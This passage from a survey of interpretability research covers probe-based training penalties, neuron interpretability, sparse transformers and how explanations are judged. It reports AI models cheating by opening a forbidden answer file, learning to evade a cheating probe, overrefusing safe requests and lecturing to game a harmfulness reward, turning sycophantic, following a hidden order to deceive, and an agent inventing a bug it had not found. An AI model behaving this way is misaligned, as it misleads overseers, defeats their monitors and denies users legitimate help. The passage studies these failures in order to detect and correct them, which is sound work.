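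The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so its results did not come from making fewer claims. The probes also rated its corrections about as accurately as before, so it had not learned to produce text that misled them. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the training setup, in which the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a related system that also keeps its scoring model frozen during training. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so a consistent Gemini error could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

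### When training defeats the detector

A frozen copy matters because a model can lower a detector's score in two ways. Suppose the detector reads the first number of an activation, and a dishonest answer produces (3, 0). The model can learn to answer honestly, or it can keep answering dishonestly and learn to represent the dishonest answer as (0, 3), which the detector scores as 0. Training can make the second change directly if it adjusts the same activations that the detector reads.

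Fel and colleagues compared these arrangements on a number puzzle. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, could solve the puzzle honestly or look up the answer in a file that its instructions told it not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × (how strongly the probe detects cheating)

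This nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly by the end. The improvement carried over to a task the researchers had not trained the model on, chess problems with a forbidden file of solutions.

When training could adjust the activations that the probe read, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, little better than guessing. In the other arrangements, including the one with a frozen copy, it was between 87% and 90%. A new probe trained on the altered model reached at least 97% in every case, so the information was still there in a different form. But anyone still using the old probe would have had no warning if the cheating returned.

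Freezing the copy keeps training from distorting the detector's readings, but the model can still learn to exploit them through the text it writes. Fel and colleagues also trained two models to avoid harmful answers, using only a score computed from the frozen copy's activations as the reward. On a standard set of harmful requests, the models' harmfulness scores fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that resembled harmful ones. After much longer training, they answered with long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which earned very high rewards.

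### Penalising the use of a concept

A model that refuses harmful requests has to recognise harm, so it would be a mistake to train away every trace of the concept. Fel and colleagues therefore also tried penalising only the effect that a concept has on the output:

penalty = average of ν²

Here ν measures how much the output changes as the activation varies along the concept's direction. The penalty is zero if the model represents the concept but the output does not depend on it.

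Fel and colleagues used a classifier's internal features to try to change how it detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A language model looked through the features of a sparse autoencoder and picked out those that did not show the disease itself, such as tubes, electrode leads and text at the edge of the image. Fel and colleagues then penalised the classifier for relying on these features.

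They measured accuracy separately for four groups of patients: those with and without the disease, each split by whether they had a drain. In the worst group, accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training. With the penalty, it matched the 56.0% that the same classifier reached when trained on properly balanced images, and several versions exceeded that. Each group had only 25 test patients, and 56% is barely better than a coin toss, so this is far from a usable medical tool. It is still a rare example of the complete sequence DARPA's planners hoped for, in which someone finds out what a system relies on and uses that to correct it.

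The same penalty also worked on a fault with no obvious source in the training data. The open model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic when developers train it on pairs of better and worse answers, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of those answers to be sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples barely helped, but penalising reliance on the direction for sycophancy kept sycophancy at its earlier level and preserved most of the gains from training. A newly trained probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly afterwards.

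### Training what a model would say

Gurnee and colleagues tested a way to change a model's internal states without using a detector during training. Their experiments with the Jacobian lens suggested that a model reasons partly with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what a model would say when asked to reflect should also change how it acts when it isn't asked to reflect.

The procedure, which they call counterfactual reflection training, has four steps:

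1. Start Claude Haiku 4.5 on one of about ten thousand tasks and stop it partway through.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles, and train the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

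The training never rewards good conduct in the task itself. The researchers then tested the model without any such question. In one test, the model had to report on the progress of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is completely dishonest. In another test, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

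After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens while the model was still reading the task. To test whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for such words. In the test with the invented bug, the trained model's score rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, so nearly all the improvement depended on those directions. In the deception test, the trained model's score rose to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, to 0.48. About three quarters of the gap between the two models remained, and the removed directions do not explain it.

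## Is complete understanding of a network attainable?

Researchers have made one model more honest and prevented many of a web agent's mistakes using only a partial explanation of why the models behaved as they did. Some researchers think the field should accept such partial understanding and make the most of it, while others still want to explain the whole network.

In a trivial sense a complete account already exists, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it and get its output for any input. Complete understanding would require a shorter description that people can follow and that stays accurate on inputs nobody has tried. One sentence is enough to describe the counting network this way. Nobody knows whether such a description exists for a large language model. Even Chris Olah has suggested that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter",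 according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

### Judging research by useful tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team found progress disappointing, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as large models acting as agents and writing long chains of thought. Using tools and holding long conversations also involves much more complicated computation than predicting a single token.

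Some of the team's other reasons are technical. A feature may be spread over several layers as well as many neurons. Self-repair makes it hard to interpret the results of interventions. And sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away".

The team now starts from a practical goal and looks for a task on current models that would show progress towards it. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested, and the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team still allows research driven by curiosity, but aims to explore for only about two weeks before looking for a task to check what it has learned.

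The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but no one knew how useful the improvements were. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful but was unrealistic, and no one knew how small the error had to be before a person could rely on the features.

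The team learned more from practical tasks. The probes for harmful prompts had been disappointing, and so were attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from models. But autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't been looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned any facts about a person. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study get better results by building a dataset for it.

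This is a convincing argument against reconstruction error as a measure of progress. It is less relevant to whether complete understanding is possible, which the team doesn't rule out. The team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants it judged by results on tasks, like any other approach. That test could undervalue full reverse-engineering, because a partial account of a network might be useless on every task even if a complete one would be very useful. The team's preference also depends on wanting results within about ten years, especially within the two to five years in which it thinks very powerful AI might arrive.

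### What a partial tool can miss

The interpretability researcher Leo Gao and others still defend the ambitious aim. They worry mainly that partial tools may fail where people most need assurance. Researchers can test a tool only on misbehaviour that they know how to produce and recognise, but future models may misbehave in ways that nobody has thought of. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It warns that researchers can succeed at any task without advancing the goal it stands for, and that they should keep looking for ways this might happen.

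Some evidence suggests that failures cluster on the inputs where an explanation is most needed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the method explained least about the kind of input someone would use to get around a safeguard. Average scores can hide this because such inputs are rare.

The argument shows that complete understanding would be valuable, but not that it is attainable. It also counts against nearly complete explanations, since the missing 1% could be the part that matters. Defenders of the ambitious aim therefore need either a complete account or a way to limit the harm the unexplained part could do.

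### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they gave up on reading neurons directly. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In the most famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

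In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and the rest of the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

An explanation this abstract could fit by coincidence, because almost any two things have some feature in common. It is more credible because it also fits other pictures. The neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

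Cammarata also tested more generally whether networks put unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of room. If they do, smaller networks should have more neurons with unrelated meanings. He trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions were less specific but still coherent. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each. Hardly any neurons in the original network's last layer were readable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. This is good evidence that superposition doesn't explain the neurons with unrelated meanings in InceptionV1, though it may not extend to language models, which have to represent many more kinds of thing than image classifiers do.

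Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related cases. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Another neuron, for "pr", was also active on some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in both.

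### From 1.7% to 90%

From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

The two figures measure different things, and the blogger thezvi warned readers not to treat them as a like-for-like rise. One difference is the unit. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

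activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the MLP's input, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. The first factor works as a gate because the function SiLU stays close to zero unless g · x is positive. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Cammarata counts these directions as separate poles. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each pole.

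The standard was also stricter in 2023, when GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron and the explanation had to account for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. A neuron with one obvious function can fail this test. Suppose that over 10,000 tokens a neuron's activation is 10 on ten tokens about the Titanic, +0.6 on 2,500 other tokens and −0.6 on another 2,500, with no clear pattern, and zero on the rest. "It detects the Titanic" describes the strong activations well but accounts for only about 36% of the variation.

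A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata re-examined it with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools and the more lenient standard both contributed, but the figures don't show how much of the rise came from each.

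### Whether the weak activations matter

The choice of standard depends on whether a model uses its neurons' weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts each time the model ran raised its prediction error by 2.9%. On average, then, the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. But if the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens whose error had been average before, the error on those tokens would nearly quadruple.

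They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really do have unrelated roles. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role that concerns tornadoes, so the label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but incomplete.

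Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and other models used the descriptions to make predictions. These predictions deserve different amounts of weight:

| Test of the descriptions | Result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a neuron will be active in a passage or in random text | 95% correct | Random text is seldom a near miss |
| Replace a neuron with activations simulated from its description | repairs 73% of the damage that can be repaired | The rest of the neuron's effect is unexplained |
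| Write new text that activates a neuron | stronger than anything in 10 billion tokens | The neuron may have other roles |

The last result is the most impressive because the text was new and could easily have failed to activate the neuron. However, all three tests used fairly ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still be accurate on gibberish, jailbreaks, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt does.

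### What a neuron adds to the stream

Cammarata and the 2023 project mostly judged neurons by what activates them. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each neuron adds its activation a, multiplied by one fixed direction w, to the residual stream:

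contribution = a × w

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on the output each time. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This effect is easy to describe, but the neuron's automatic label omits it because the label describes only when the neuron is active.

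Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' directions. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's direction kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented something related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could also steer a model about as well as trained methods.

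These results and Goodfire's support each other because different organisations obtained them using different models and definitions. Together with the circuits that Arora and colleagues built from neurons, they make a strong case that researchers dismissed neurons too soon.

The case is weaker for other parts of a network. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle, but *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that trained models favour particular ones, possibly because a few MLP neurons supply most of the input to those axes. Even so, a favoured axis need not have a single meaning. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for the MLPs, the residual stream and attention, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

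### Why readable parts may not be enough

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look like neurons with unrelated meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also objects that every label could be right and still miss what neurons do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would reveal this, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons.

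One possible reply is that a combination can matter only if something later in the network responds to it, and that this later component might also be a readable neuron. Cammarata uses similar reasoning about another famous example from InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. He now dismisses the example because no later neuron responds to that combination.

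The reply doesn't cover every case, because contributions to the output can add up. Suppose "refuse" has a logit 1 higher than "comply", and two unrelated neurons each add 0.6 to "comply". Either neuron alone leaves "refuse" ahead by 0.4, but together they put "comply" ahead by 0.2, even though no neuron represents the combination. Someone who had measured both contributions could work this out for one prompt, but to predict it for other prompts they would also have to know which ones activate both neurons.

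Superposition creates accidental connections between features, which are a further obstacle. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a single-layer transformer, broke it down into connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. They say that nobody previously had a trained transformer in which they could identify particular interference weights. Doing the same in a model with dozens of layers would be much harder, since an accidental connection can affect many later ones.

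Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each placed piece limits where the others can go. Larger models also have more narrowly specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore suggests that it may be easier to understand an entire network than to pick out a vague concept such as deception from a mass of unlabelled neurons, though he describes the boldest version of this claim as highly speculative. If he is right, it would weaken the pragmatic team's assumption that full understanding is far out of reach, but so far there is much more evidence about individual parts of networks than about how those parts fit together.

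### Building networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to train a network to be readable from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He had more hope for breaking down the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts people can interpret, as Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* reports.

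The weight-sparse transformer applies this idea to the connections. During training, developers force most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. An ordinary neuron in a model as wide as Kimi K3 can read all 7,168 of them. If all but ten of its input weights were zero, a person could list all its inputs.

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) looked for the circuits behind 106 programming concepts, such as loops and built-in functions, in an eight-layer sparse transformer that writes Python code. Some of the 63,800 prompts contained a keyword without the code structure that normally goes with it, which separated the parts of the network that respond to the word from those that respond to the concept. Wilam found a circuit for every concept, but this is a favourable test because programming languages have strict rules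 and few keywords.

The main drawback of sparse models is the extra computation they need. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a matrix with a million weights has 1,000 that affect the result. A standard chip still multiplies all million unless special software or hardware skips the zeros. A sparse model with as many nonzero weights as an ordinary one could therefore need up to a thousand times the arithmetic. Developers can avoid this by making the model smaller, but then it will usually be less capable. The DeepMind team saw some progress on readable designs but no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

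A change that sacrifices less performance may also do less to make a network understandable. In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced the nonlinear function in a model's MLPs with one called SoLU, which raised the share of neurons with a readily apparent meaning from 35% to 60% without reducing performance. But the change may have hidden other features and made the remaining neurons even harder to interpret, which the share of readable neurons would not reveal. InceptionV1 is a more encouraging precedent because it became readable through changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn.

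### Grading an explanation

Disputes like the one over neurons are hard to settle while each group chooses its own test. Barez and colleagues therefore propose a common framework that evaluates claims about a network's internals on five dimensions. They also cite recent work by Biderman, Orgad and others that calls for claims to be reproducible, falsifiable, and more useful for evaluating models and for other applications.

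It makes sense to grade a finding's usefulness separately from its correctness. Researchers edited a fact in layers where it didn't seem to be stored, so a finding can be useful without being a correct explanation, and a correct one can have no practical use. The explanation that mistranslated training examples caused Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language answers does well on both, because it led researchers to a fault that they could confirm and developers could correct.

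A grade also needs to reflect what the understanding is for. Someone filtering harmful requests needs a detector that works on new prompts and may not care how it works. A developer who wants to say that a model has no hidden goal needs evidence about everything in the model, which a sample can't provide. If auditors examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and found no suspicious-looking ones, the model could still contain up to about 1,800 of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. AI agents could in principle examine every neuron, but they would still have to check what the neurons do in combination.
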